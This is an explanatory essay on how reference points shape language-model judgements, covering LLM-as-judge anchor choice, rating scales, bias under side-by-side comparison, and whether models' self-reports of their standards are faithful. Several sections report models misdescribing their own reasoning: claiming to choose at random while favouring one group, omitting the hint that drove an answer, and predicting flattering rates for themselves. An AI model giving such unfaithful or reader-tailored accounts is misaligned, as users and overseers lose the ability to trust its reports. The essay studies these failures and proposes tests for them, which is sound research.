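A question's wording can also shift a model's answer, even when the prompt contains all the numbers. *More or Less Wrong* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) introduces MathComp, a test built from 300 pairs of short arithmetic problems. One pair might describe how long Person A and Person B spend cleaning each week, and the model must say whether B's total is more than, less than or equal to A's. Each pair comes with 14 prompts. Some are neutral, some ask a direct question containing "more", "less" or "equal", and some add a remark such as "Person A often spends more". The wording appears either before or after the problems.

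The researchers tested a larger and a smaller model from each of the GPT, Claude and Qwen families in May 2025. For each answer *y*, they measured how often a model gave it when it was wrong:

$$\text{DirErr}(y) = \frac{\text{number of times the model wrongly answers } y}{\text{number of questions where } y \text{ is wrong}}$$

With neutral wording at the start, the rate of wrong "more" answers ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 93% for Qwen2.5-3B. Adding "more" or "less" to the prompt generally led the models to give that word as a wrong answer more often. The models had rarely answered "equal" by mistake, but when the prompt contained "equal", the rate of this error rose as high as 94%. The two strongest models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, made fewer such errors. When the models could reason freely in writing, most error rates fell below 30%.

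Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't fit the general pattern. Its rate of wrong "more" answers was 26% or 46% with neutral wording, depending on the position. The rate was 20% to 28% when the prompt contained "more", and 51% to 58% when it contained a remark with "less". Shafiei and colleagues noticed this reversal in prompts that described a person's race or gender, and suggested that associations with those descriptions might override the wording. But these figures come from prompts without such descriptions.

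A simpler explanation is that the remark concerns Person A, while the answer concerns Person B. If A often spends less, then B presumably spends more. The model may therefore have followed the meaning of the remark, while weaker models followed the word. This would still be a mistake, because the numbers in the problem determine the answer, but a different one from repeating a word. Changing the remark to be about Person B would test this.

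### Which item is the subject

A similar mix-up occurred when the models had to write their reasoning and answer in a fixed format. They often solved the problem correctly but then wrote that A spends less than B, and answered "less". MathComp counts this as an error, because the expected answer was that B spends *more* than A. The two sentences describe the same fact but swap the subject and the *referent*, the item that serves as the standard. The models apparently chose the subject that let them reuse the word in the prompt.

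The choice of reference point matters to readers because it suggests which item to treat as normal. "Cycling is riskier than driving" and "driving is safer than cycling" are logically equivalent, but the first presents driving as the normal way to travel and the second presents cycling that way.

Judgements of similarity can change when the two items swap roles. The psychologist Amos Tversky made this point in 1977 against theories that treated similarity as a kind of distance, which would have to be the same in both directions. In his best-known example, people considered North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. As *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026) explains, his account gives different weights to each item's distinctive features, depending on which item is the referent. In a simplified form, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

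$$S(a, b) = \text{shared} - \alpha \times (\text{only in } a) - \beta \times (\text{only in } b)$$

People focus on the subject, so α, the weight on the subject's distinctive features, is larger than β, the weight on the referent's. Suppose someone knows five features that the two countries share, two that only North Korea has and eight that only China has. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 5 − 1.6 − 1.6 = 1.8, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 6.4 − 0.4 = −1.8. The similarity is higher when the better-known country is the referent.

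The psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued in the 1970s that some members of a category are natural reference points for the rest. Round numbers are an example, since "99 is almost 100" sounds normal but "100 is almost 99" sounds odd.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends collecting similarity ratings from language models as psychologists do from people. There seems to be no published test of whether current models show Tversky's asymmetry, although it would be easy to run. Researchers could choose pairs in which one item is much better known than the other, then ask for each rating in both directions, in fresh calls. They could also ask a model to compare two risks in one sentence and record which one it uses as the referent. If a user has mentioned that she drives every day, a considerate writer would compare cycling with driving rather than the reverse. MathComp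 suggests that a model might instead follow whichever adjective the user chose.

### Three ways to judge which answer is better

No measurement can settle which of two essays or two chatbot answers is better. Developers still need to rank their models, so they often ask another model to judge.

The judge can score one answer at a time, for example 7 out of 10. The reference point is then its standard for a 7, which comes from its training or from written criteria. It can also compare two answers to the same prompt, usually in both orders to cancel out any preference for a position. Each answer is then the reference point for the other, so the judge doesn't need a standard for a 7. But the comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good.

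Comparing every pair also gets expensive. Ranking 22 models on 750 prompts takes 173,250 comparisons. To save money, popular benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare every model with a single anchor model, which takes about 16,000 comparisons. A model's score is the share of prompts on which it beats the anchor model. This method assumes that if A beats the anchor model and the anchor model beats B, then A would beat B. Judges' verdicts on individual prompts sometimes break this rule, perhaps because different rivals draw attention to different qualities.

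### Why the best model makes a poor anchor model

Suppose A is slightly better than B and would beat it on 60% of prompts. A common formula gives each model a strength, and a model's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both models' strengths. A could then have a strength of 3 and B a strength of 2. The table shows what happens if A and B are each compared with an anchor model on 750 prompts instead of with each other. The three anchor models have strengths of 57, 2.45 and 0.105, and the calculation assumes that A's and B's results are independent.

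| Anchor model | A beats it | B beats it | Prompts on which exactly one of them beats it | Chance that B finishes ahead of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 5% | 3.4% | 60 | about 6% |
| Middling | 55% | 45% | 379 | under 0.01% |
| Very weak | 96.6% | 95% | 60 | about 6% |

When both models lose to the anchor model, or both beat it, we can't tell from that prompt which of them is better. With a very strong or very weak anchor model, this happens on 690 of the 750 prompts.

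Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, found this pattern in real evaluations. They used each of 22 models in turn as the anchor on Arena-Hard, with five judges. Middling anchors produced the most accurate rankings. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the worst anchor was the strongest model, OpenAI's o3, which beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts.

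They also measured how often an anchor model separates two others, counting a narrow loss and a clear loss as different results. This happened in 45% of cases with o3 and 61% with o3 Mini, the best anchor model. To detect a model that wins 55% of the prompts that separate it from a rival, an evaluator needs 617 such prompts. That requires 1,372 prompts in total with o3 as the anchor model or 1,012 with o3 Mini, but Arena-Hard has 750.

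The researchers then compared the rankings with one based on people's votes, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For one judge, τ was 0.505 with the best anchor model and 0.200 with the worst, which means the ranking agreed with people on about 75% and 60% of pairs respectively. The gap in τ between the best and worst anchor models was smaller for the other four judges, at between 0.18 and 0.23.

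These gaps probably overstate how much an evaluator would gain over the worst anchor model by picking a sensible one in advance. For every judge, the ranking from the best anchor model agreed with people more than the ranking from all 173,250 comparisons did. A single anchor model is unlikely to be better than the full set, so the best of the 22 probably did well partly by luck.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding anchor models where possible. With three models or fewer, comparing every pair takes no more work. If a study compares one newly trained model with existing ones, the new model is the natural anchor, but researchers should not draw conclusions about how the others compare with each other. For a full leaderboard, they recommend a mid-ranked anchor and a trial run on a small sample, since ten prompts were usually enough to identify the least informative anchors. The anchor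 also has to change as the field improves, because a model that ranks in the middle one year may lose to every other model the next.

### How the rating scale changes the rating

Scoring one item at a time avoids rivals and anchor models, but the scale itself becomes part of the standard. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, asked five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, to rate the political leaning, sentiment or toxicity of short texts. They used 16 scales. Some allowed only whole numbers and some allowed decimals, some had negative values and some didn't, and they ranged from 3 to 21 points. To compare ratings from different scales, the researchers converted each rating *r* on a scale from *a* to *b* to a number between 0 and 1:

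$$z = \frac{r - a}{b - a}$$

Changing one feature of the scale moved the converted score by about 0.10 on average. It also moved about 20% of texts between the lower, middle and upper thirds of the scale. Adding detailed written criteria to the prompt made almost no difference.

Part of this is rounding. A 3-point scale of whole numbers allows only 0, 0.5 and 1, so rounding alone would move evenly spread scores by an average of 0.125, compared with a scale that allows decimals. The actual scores moved by 0.146. On a 21-point scale, rounding would account for only about 0.013, but the scores moved by 0.078. Some of the rest may be random variation between runs.

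Toxicity was by far the most sensitive. Between 29% and 40% of texts changed category, depending on the feature, compared with 8% to 10% for sentiment. Adding negative numbers had the largest effect. A scale from −5 to +5 suits sentiment, which runs from negative to positive, but not toxicity, which runs from none to a lot. The models appeared to use 0 for "not toxic" even when the scale started at −5. The researchers' formula then converts a harmless comment's rating of 0 to 0.5, the middle of the scale, whereas on a scale from 0 to 10 the same rating converts to 0.

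### People judged alone and side by side

The choice between isolated and joint evaluation has more serious effects when the items are people. Suppose a school is hiring a maths teacher, and the prompt gives only the candidates' names, Mary and James. A researcher can ask in separate prompts whether the school should hire Mary and whether it should hire James, or ask in one prompt which of the two it should hire.

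Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, converted existing tests of social bias into both formats and ran them on open models, with ten in the main analysis. Their measure, the parity gap, is the rate at which a model favours one group minus the rate at which it favours the other. It is 0 if the model treats the groups alike and 1 or −1 if it always favours the same one.

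The gap was almost always larger in the forced comparisons. In a test with desirable outcomes such as a job, Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of about 0 when it judged men and women separately, but 0.77 in favour of women when it had to choose between them, meaning it chose the woman about 88% of the time. In another test, most of the models almost always attributed a toxic statement to the man. The difference between the formats disappeared when the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer.

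Written reasoning made the comparisons more lopsided. Without it, Llama's gap in the test of desirable outcomes was 0.24. Reasoning had the opposite effect on river lengths and arithmetic, where there was a right answer. When Mary and James differ only in name, a model that reasons its way to a choice has to base its reasons on the names. Models that claimed to be choosing at random usually still favoured the same group when the researchers swapped the options.

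A forced choice can reveal that a model favours one option, but it exaggerates how strongly. A model might rate Mary 8.1 and James 8.0. If asked about each separately, it would recommend hiring both, and the parity gap would be 0. If it had to choose, it would pick Mary every time, and the gap would be 1. For a school with one vacancy, the gap of 1 is the relevant figure, because James doesn't get the job however small the difference in ratings.

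*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon et al., 2026) found that comparison can increase bias even without a forced choice. The study used an existing set of 2,019 tweets in African-American Vernacular English, which crowdworkers had rewritten in Standard American English with the same meaning. Models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness, either separately or side by side. The models could give both versions the same rating in either format, but the ratings differed more when the two appeared together. This fits Marks and Vollberg's finding that models spread their ratings out when they see several amounts in one list. However, the increase in bias wasn't consistent across versions of Llama.

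The researchers also trained a model to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This reduced the bias on some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over to side-by-side ratings. A company that tests its hiring tool on single applications and then uses it to rank applicants could therefore miss much of the bias.

### When a stable ranking is enough

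A shift in scores may do no harm if the items stay in the same order. Someone who wants the best of five draft emails doesn't care whether it scores 7 or 9, and a moderator who can read only 50 comments a day just needs the 50 most toxic.

We can't tell from Jo and colleagues' main results whether texts keep their order when the scale changes. A new scale could raise every score by 0.10, which would leave the ranking unchanged, or raise half of the scores and lower the other half by 0.10, which would make many texts change places. The average size of the change would be the same in both cases. The researchers could check the order with the ratings they already have. The problem with toxicity and negative numbers might be fairly harmless for rankings, because moving the zero point can change the category of many texts without changing their order.

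A stable order isn't enough when a fixed score triggers a decision. If a website automatically deletes comments with a converted score above 0.67, a change of scale could delete thousands more, even if the ranking is perfect. The same problem affects pass marks and comparisons of toxicity between two studies that used different scales. A ranking also can't show whether the top candidate is good enough to hire. For these uses, the scale has to stay fixed, and someone has to check what its scores mean by comparing them with cases that people have already judged.

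Users also cannot assume the order is stable. Changing only the anchor model reordered the models in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' rankings, and changing the format turned Llama's equal treatment of men and women into a strong preference. A swap between two middling models on a leaderboard may matter little, but a swap between the top two applicants for a job changes who is hired.

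## Whether the standard a model states is the one it used

Suppose the school asks its assistant why it preferred Mary to James, and the assistant replies that it compared their teaching experience. The prompt contained only their names, so the reply can't be true. Marcuzzi and colleagues saw a real case in which models described their choices as random but kept favouring the same group.

Most explanations are harder to prove false. If an assistant calls cycling "somewhat risky" and then says it was comparing cycling with driving, the user has no reason to doubt the explanation and no easy way to check it.

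### The argument for believing the model

The case for taking such an explanation at face value is short:

1. The model names a comparator, such as driving.
2. What it names comes from the process that produced its judgement.
3. So the comparator governed the judgement.

Readers can easily check whether a model has named a comparator, but the comparator may not tell them much. For example, "compared with everyday activities" gives a comparison class without a threshold, so readers can predict very little from it about what else the model would call risky.

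The claim that the comparator a model names comes from the process that produced its verdict is much harder to support. By the time the user asks, the verdict is already in the conversation, and the model can construct a reason to fit it, as models often did in Lehmann and colleagues' factual comparisons. The model could also name driving simply because people often compare cycling with driving, without drawing on how it reached its own judgement. Or it could choose a comparator to suit the user, for example driving because she has mentioned her car.

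An explanation that arises in one of these ways can still be correct. If nearly all assistants judge cycling against driving, a guess of "driving" will usually be right.

A model can also name a standard that it considered but that didn't determine its verdict. For example, it might consider both driving and motorcycling in its written reasoning and later name driving, even though only a change to the motorcycling comparison would have changed its verdict.

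A standard stated in the prompt can have almost no effect on what a model does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told small open models to answer trivia questions only if their chance of being right was above a stated threshold. When the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. In a simpler test, Moon gave the models the chance that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule. Even a model that responded only gradually around the right threshold could score 0.22.

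If one of these models had said it answered because it was over 90% sure, it would have been repeating the prompt rather than describing its decision. Larger models probably do better. Moon cites an earlier study in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at high thresholds they would have scored better by never answering.

### Reports of trained preferences

To test a model's account of its own standards, researchers need to know the right answer and make sure that the model can't guess it from common sense. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, managed both by giving models random preferences. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, with Macbeth choosing between flats, Thor between refrigerators, and so on. Each kind of item had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height,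 and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100. The character always chose the option with the higher total:

$$V(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, adjusted to a common scale, and $w_i$ is that attribute's weight. The models were given 50 choices by each character but not the weights. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so the models could not infer the weights from common sense.

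After this training, the researchers used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights each model was using. In separate calls, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. So the reports contained information about what the models had learned, but a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only 29% of the variation in the weights.

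Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For comparison, the highest correlation they found in studies of people was about 0.80.

Training in self-report also helped with preferences that nobody had trained into the models. When choosing for 100 new characters, such as picking a cereal for Jean Valjean, the models relied on their existing ideas of what each character would like. The training raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

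This transfer suggests that the models learned something more general than how to recite Macbeth's tastes. But common sense could explain it, because these preferences weren't random. A model with a built-in assumption that most people like cheap cereal may choose the cheap one and also report a large weight on price, without using any information about its own choices. The training might then have taught it only to express such assumptions on the right scale. Checking whether a model's reports match its own weights better than they match another model's would help to settle this.

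A weight also differs from a reference point, because it specifies how much ceiling height matters rather than how high a ceiling has to be to count as high. The experiment could not have revealed that standard, because Macbeth picks the same flat whatever ceiling height he regards as normal. Subtracting the same reference point from both options leaves the difference between them unchanged, as it does for a model that maximises expected value.

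### Stored facts and shared components

A model might accurately report the weights behind its decisions without examining those decisions. Training on Macbeth's choices could have taught the model a fact such as "Macbeth likes low ceilings", which it recalls like any other fact. Plunkett and colleagues raise a similar possibility, and Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make it part of a wider critique in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They argue that introspection in the strong sense requires an accurate report that depends on something the prompt alone doesn't reveal, and that the model must also have an internal state that is *about* another of its internal states. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity gets too large could be very accurate without meeting the second condition.

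For a user who wants to know what "risky" meant, an accurate fact stored in training would be as useful as introspection. But such a fact can only describe standards that stay the same across conversations. In the invented conversation about cycling, the assistant's reference point was the brother's motorcycle, which mattered only because the user had mentioned it. To name the motorcycle, the assistant would have to infer it from the conversation, as an outside reader might, or have some access to how it reached its verdict. Plunkett and colleagues' experiments don't test either ability.

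In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for signs of such access inside a model. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on characters' choices and saved versions of it during training. An early version already chose well. The weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but the weights it reported correlated at only about 0.25 with those behind its choices. In a later version, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had received no training in self-report. A model can therefore follow a rule quite well before it can describe it. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well but never learned to report accurately when trained in the usual way.

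The researchers then used the two versions as starting points for 32 pairs of models and trained each pair on a new character. The models built on the late version reported their weights accurately, and those built on the early version didn't. For every model, the researchers scored how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two sets of scores, where 1 would mean an identical pattern, averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. Reporting depended most on layer 38 of the network in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but it depended most on layer 49 in the others.

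This result is the most direct evidence that a report can come from the process that made the judgement. A stored fact could also explain it, if the model uses that fact both to choose and to report. All the accurate models came from one version and all the inaccurate ones from the other, so another difference between the versions may have contributed to the result.

### Self-descriptions that fit any assistant

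If a model has inside knowledge of its own behaviour, it should predict that behaviour better than someone could from a general idea of AI assistants. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this on nine evaluations, with 12 model entries from six developers (three models appear twice, with and without reasoning). One evaluation measured, for each exam subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The researchers correlated these rates with the model's own predictions for each subject.

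| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model choosing which of two situations fits it better | 0.22 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
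| Other models on themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking it about itself. When a model could see the exact questions, its answers about itself matched its own behaviour (0.27) only slightly better than other models' behaviour (0.25). The three leading models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller models.

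The correlation of 0.04 is low partly because models often predicted that they would never show the behavior being tested. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in to pushback 0% of the time in every subject, and the researchers count a constant prediction as zero correlation. A model that has to choose between two situations can't deny the behavior in both, which may explain much of the rise to 0.22.

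On some evaluations, the models also differed little from one another, so there was little for each to describe about itself in particular. Mostly the same exam subjects were hard for all of them, and only about 4% of the reliable variation there was specific to one model. On tests of whether agents break policies, as much as 97% was specific to one model, but the models' descriptions of themselves were still close to useless.

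Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, reached a similar result with judgements about sentences. They asked 21 open models which of two sentences was better English and also measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability. If a model had special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a near-identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random start. They found no such advantage. These models had no training in self-report, so the result doesn't conflict with Plunkett and colleagues' gains. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports that models' numerical ratings of emotional states depend little on whom the question is about.

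If comparators work the same way, "I was comparing it with driving" means little more than "assistants usually compare cycling with driving". That may be true and useful, but the user could have learned it from any other assistant.

Blandfort and Pawar also found that, on the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. These flattering predictions make it more plausible that a model would adapt its stated standard to the reader, for instance by telling a keen cyclist that it had compared cycling with motorcycling and a worried parent that it had compared cycling with driving. But they aren't direct evidence that models do this.

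### Explanations that leave out the cause

In 2023, Miles Turpin and co-workers showed that a model's written reasoning can omit what drove its answer. They gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and co-workers found that reasoning models often use a hint in the prompt without acknowledging it.

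Plunkett and colleagues point out that these studies test whether models mention an influence unprompted, not whether they could report it if asked. Even so, the studies give reason to doubt stated reference points. An assistant could call a rent high because of a stray number in the prompt, then give a sensible explanation about the local market.

A user can instead ask what would have changed the verdict, which comes close to asking for the threshold. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on such questions. In one task, a model used a house's floor area and its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to judge whether it cost more than $1.5 million. The model then suggested changes to the house meant to reverse its answer, and the researchers checked them by having it judge the changed house in a fresh call. They had already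 collected the model's answers for every possible combination of features, so they knew the smallest change that would have worked.

When the models weren't asked for the smallest change, their suggestions nearly always worked but were much larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to make a house expensive enough, it proposed the largest house on offer in 46% of cases, which isn't exactly a mistake given the request. When the researchers did ask for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. In a simpler task about people's incomes, the share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest effective change only 15% of the time.

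Random variation in the answers explains little of this. In a check with Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of the failed suggestions failed again with all 50 rewordings of the task. A possible cause appears in the written reasoning of one DeepSeek model, which discussed the decision as if another model had made it and never addressed what the DeepSeek model itself would answer.

These models are more than a year old, but the stronger ones did no better than the weaker ones. The results give reason to doubt an assistant's answer when a user asks for the lowest rent it would call high. They don't show whether it would misidentify what it is comparing the flat with, because a model could correctly state that it is using other flats in the same city and still give the wrong threshold.

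### Cautious compared with whom?

A self-description such as "I am cautious" has its own reference point. In *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (2002), Heine, Lehman and colleagues described the problem this causes in questionnaires for people, which they called the *reference-group effect*. Suppose men in one country average 5 ft 8 in and men in another average 6 ft. A 5 ft 9 in man from the first country feels tall, while a 5 ft 11 in man from the second feels short. If both rate their height from 1 to 5, the shorter man may give himself the higher score.

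Heine and colleagues suspected that this was hiding differences between cultures. Fourteen academic specialists on Japan largely agreed on how Japanese and North Americans differ in independence and concern for the group. Yet only 42 of 76 published comparisons of East Asian and North American self-ratings found a difference in the expected direction, when chance would produce 38. The researchers then gave a questionnaire to 27 Canadians who had taught in Japan and 68 Japanese students in Canada. Each person completed it once as written, once comparing themselves with "most Japanese" and once comparing themselves with "most North Americans". People answered differently when the questionnaire named a group, and the differences between the Canadians and the Japanese were larger.

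Researchers disagree about the size of the effect. Wood, Brown and colleagues (2012), in *How Are Personality Judgments Made?*, propose that people's judgements of personality are entirely relative to a group. *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* presents evidence against the effect from ratings of social class. People in richer countries rated themselves higher, as they would if "upper class" meant the same everywhere. But a rating can be partly relative. If $x$ is a person's true level, $r$ is the average of her group and $g$ is the weight she gives to the group, then

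$$\text{self-rating} = x - g\,r \qquad\qquad \text{average self-rating in the group} = (1 - g)\,r$$

For any $g$ below 1, groups with a higher average still rate themselves higher. The pattern in social class therefore shows that class ratings are not entirely relative, but the reference group could still have a substantial effect on them.

People may also be wrong about which group they compare themselves with. *Effects of Reference Group Instructions on Big Five Trait Scores* (Lenhausen, Bleidorn and Hopwood, 2023) describes data in which 40% of about 1,200 people said they compared themselves with people in general, and 14% said people their own age. Yet the scores they gave without a specified comparison group were most similar to those they gave when told to compare themselves with people their own age. This suggests that the standard people state may differ from the one they use, but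 the evidence is thin. Changing the comparison group hardly changed the scores, and everyone received the instructions in the same order. On average scores alone, the same-age condition was the closest match for only two of the five traits.

A language model has an even wider choice of groups, because it could compare itself with other assistants, its own predecessor, human professionals or an ideal assistant. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 models how far they agreed with statements about their own tendencies, such as refusing ambiguous requests. The statements included no comparisons with other models. The answers grouped into five traits, and 151 people rated samples of the models' behaviour on the same traits. The average correlation between self-ratings and human ratings was only 0.09.

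The correlation for guardedness was −0.14, even though people and AI judges broadly agreed on which models were guarded (0.63). Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model did, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Only verbosity had a sizeable correlation, at 0.40, and with 25 models even that figure is uncertain.

Different reference groups could scramble the ratings in this way. Suppose one model refuses 30% of borderline requests and its predecessor refused 50%, while a second model refuses 10% and its predecessor refused 5%. If each compares itself with its predecessor, the first rates itself as relaxed and the second as cautious, even though the first refuses three times as often. This can't happen if all the models use the same group, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the order unchanged.

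Contreras's design can't distinguish between models using different reference groups and models not knowing how guarded they were. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that ignorance is at least part of the problem, because the models answered "How often would you give in?" badly even though estimating a rate needs no reference group.

A model can also look boastful when the group it is comparing itself with is unstated. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) reports that 24 models claimed to be 77.5% altruistic but acted altruistically only 65.6% of the time. The first figure is an average self-rating of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, converted to a percentage. The second is the share of choices that favoured other people when the models advised a friend. A self-rating of 5.65 isn't a claim to make the altruistic choice 77.5% of the time. It may mean that the model is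 more altruistic than most people, which could be true. Blandfort and Pawar's evidence of flattery is more convincing because they compared two predictions of the same rate.

Self-ratings of risk-taking raise the same question. Plunkett and colleagues recount that Jan Betley and co-workers trained models in 2025 on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour, and that the models could then report their new tendency without any hint of it in the prompt. Anyone who prefers a coin toss for $100 to a sure $50 is risk-seeking, whatever others would choose, but whether a model is "bold" depends on the group it is compared with. If a model accepts 60% of some set of gambles, while people accept 40% and other assistants accept 80%, it is bold compared with people but cautious compared with other assistants.

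Comparing a risk-seeking model with a risk-averse one can't show which group they use as a reference, because the risk-seeking model would rank as bolder against any group they shared. A version of Heine and colleagues' questionnaire might show it. A researcher could ask a model to rate its boldness without naming a group, then compared with most people, and then compared with most AI assistants. If the rating given without a named group matched only one of the other two, that would suggest which group the model uses by default. Asking each question in a fresh call would avoid the question-order problem in the study of people.

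### A direct test of the named comparator

These studies test what models report about their weights, rates, traits and decision boundaries. No published study seems to check the comparator a model names against the threshold it applies, but existing methods would be enough to run one.

Suppose a user tells an assistant that she pays $900 a month in rent and that the typical rent in Arden, her city, is $1,000. She asks whether $1,500 would be high, and the assistant answers that it would. A researcher then asks the assistant what it compared the rent with and what the lowest rent it would call high by that standard is. The assistant says that it used typical rents in Arden and would call anything above $1,300 high.

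The researcher then measures the threshold in separate calls by repeating the original conversation with different rents and fitting a curve to the answers. She leaves out the questions about the standard because naming a standard could lead the model to start using it. Suppose the threshold is $1,350, close to the stated $1,300. This is weak evidence of which comparator the model used, since $1,350 is both 35% above the typical rent in Arden and 50% above what the user pays now. She changes one figure at a time to separate the two standards.

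| Version of the conversation | Threshold if the standard is Arden's typical rent | Threshold if the standard is the user's present rent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $1,350 | $1,350 |
| Typical rent in Arden is $1,200 | $1,620 | $1,350 |
| User now pays $1,200 | $1,350 | $1,800 |
| Conversation removed, except for the question and Arden's typical rent | $1,350 | No prediction, because her rent is missing |

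If the threshold stays at $1,350 when Arden's typical rent changes but rises to $1,800 when the user's own rent does, the model named the wrong standard. Real results will probably be less clear-cut, because a model can give some weight to both rents. The researcher can therefore adapt the index from the anchoring experiment with random numbers and calculate *E*, the change in the logarithm of the threshold divided by the change in the logarithm of the comparator. *E* is 1 if the threshold rises in proportion to the comparator and 0 if it doesn't move. If the model calls a rent high when it is $350 above the typical rent, the threshold would rise from $1,350 to $1,550 and *E* would be about 0.76. The named comparator passes if its *E* is clearly above zero and clearly larger than those of the other comparators.

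Removing the conversation shows whether the user's earlier remarks affected the judgement. If the threshold changes without those remarks, but the stated comparator is Arden's typical rent in both versions, the explanation is incomplete. The researcher should also ask for the comparator again after removing the conversation. If the answer is still the user's present rent, it must be made up, because that figure is no longer in the input.

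The same set-up can test whether the model adapts its explanation to the reader. After the model gives its judgement, the researcher could attribute the follow-up question to the tenant in some calls and to her prospective landlord in others. The judgement is already in the conversation, so a difference in the comparator the model names can't reflect a difference in how it reached that judgement.

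To find out whether the explanation contains anything that couldn't be inferred from the conversation, she could show the conversation to a second model and ask it what the first was comparing the rent with. She would have to repeat this for many judgements about rents, risks and other quantities. If the first model correctly named the standard it had used in 40 cases out of 50 and the second guessed it in 39, users could rely on the first model's explanations about 80% of the time, but asking a different assistant would be almost as reliable.
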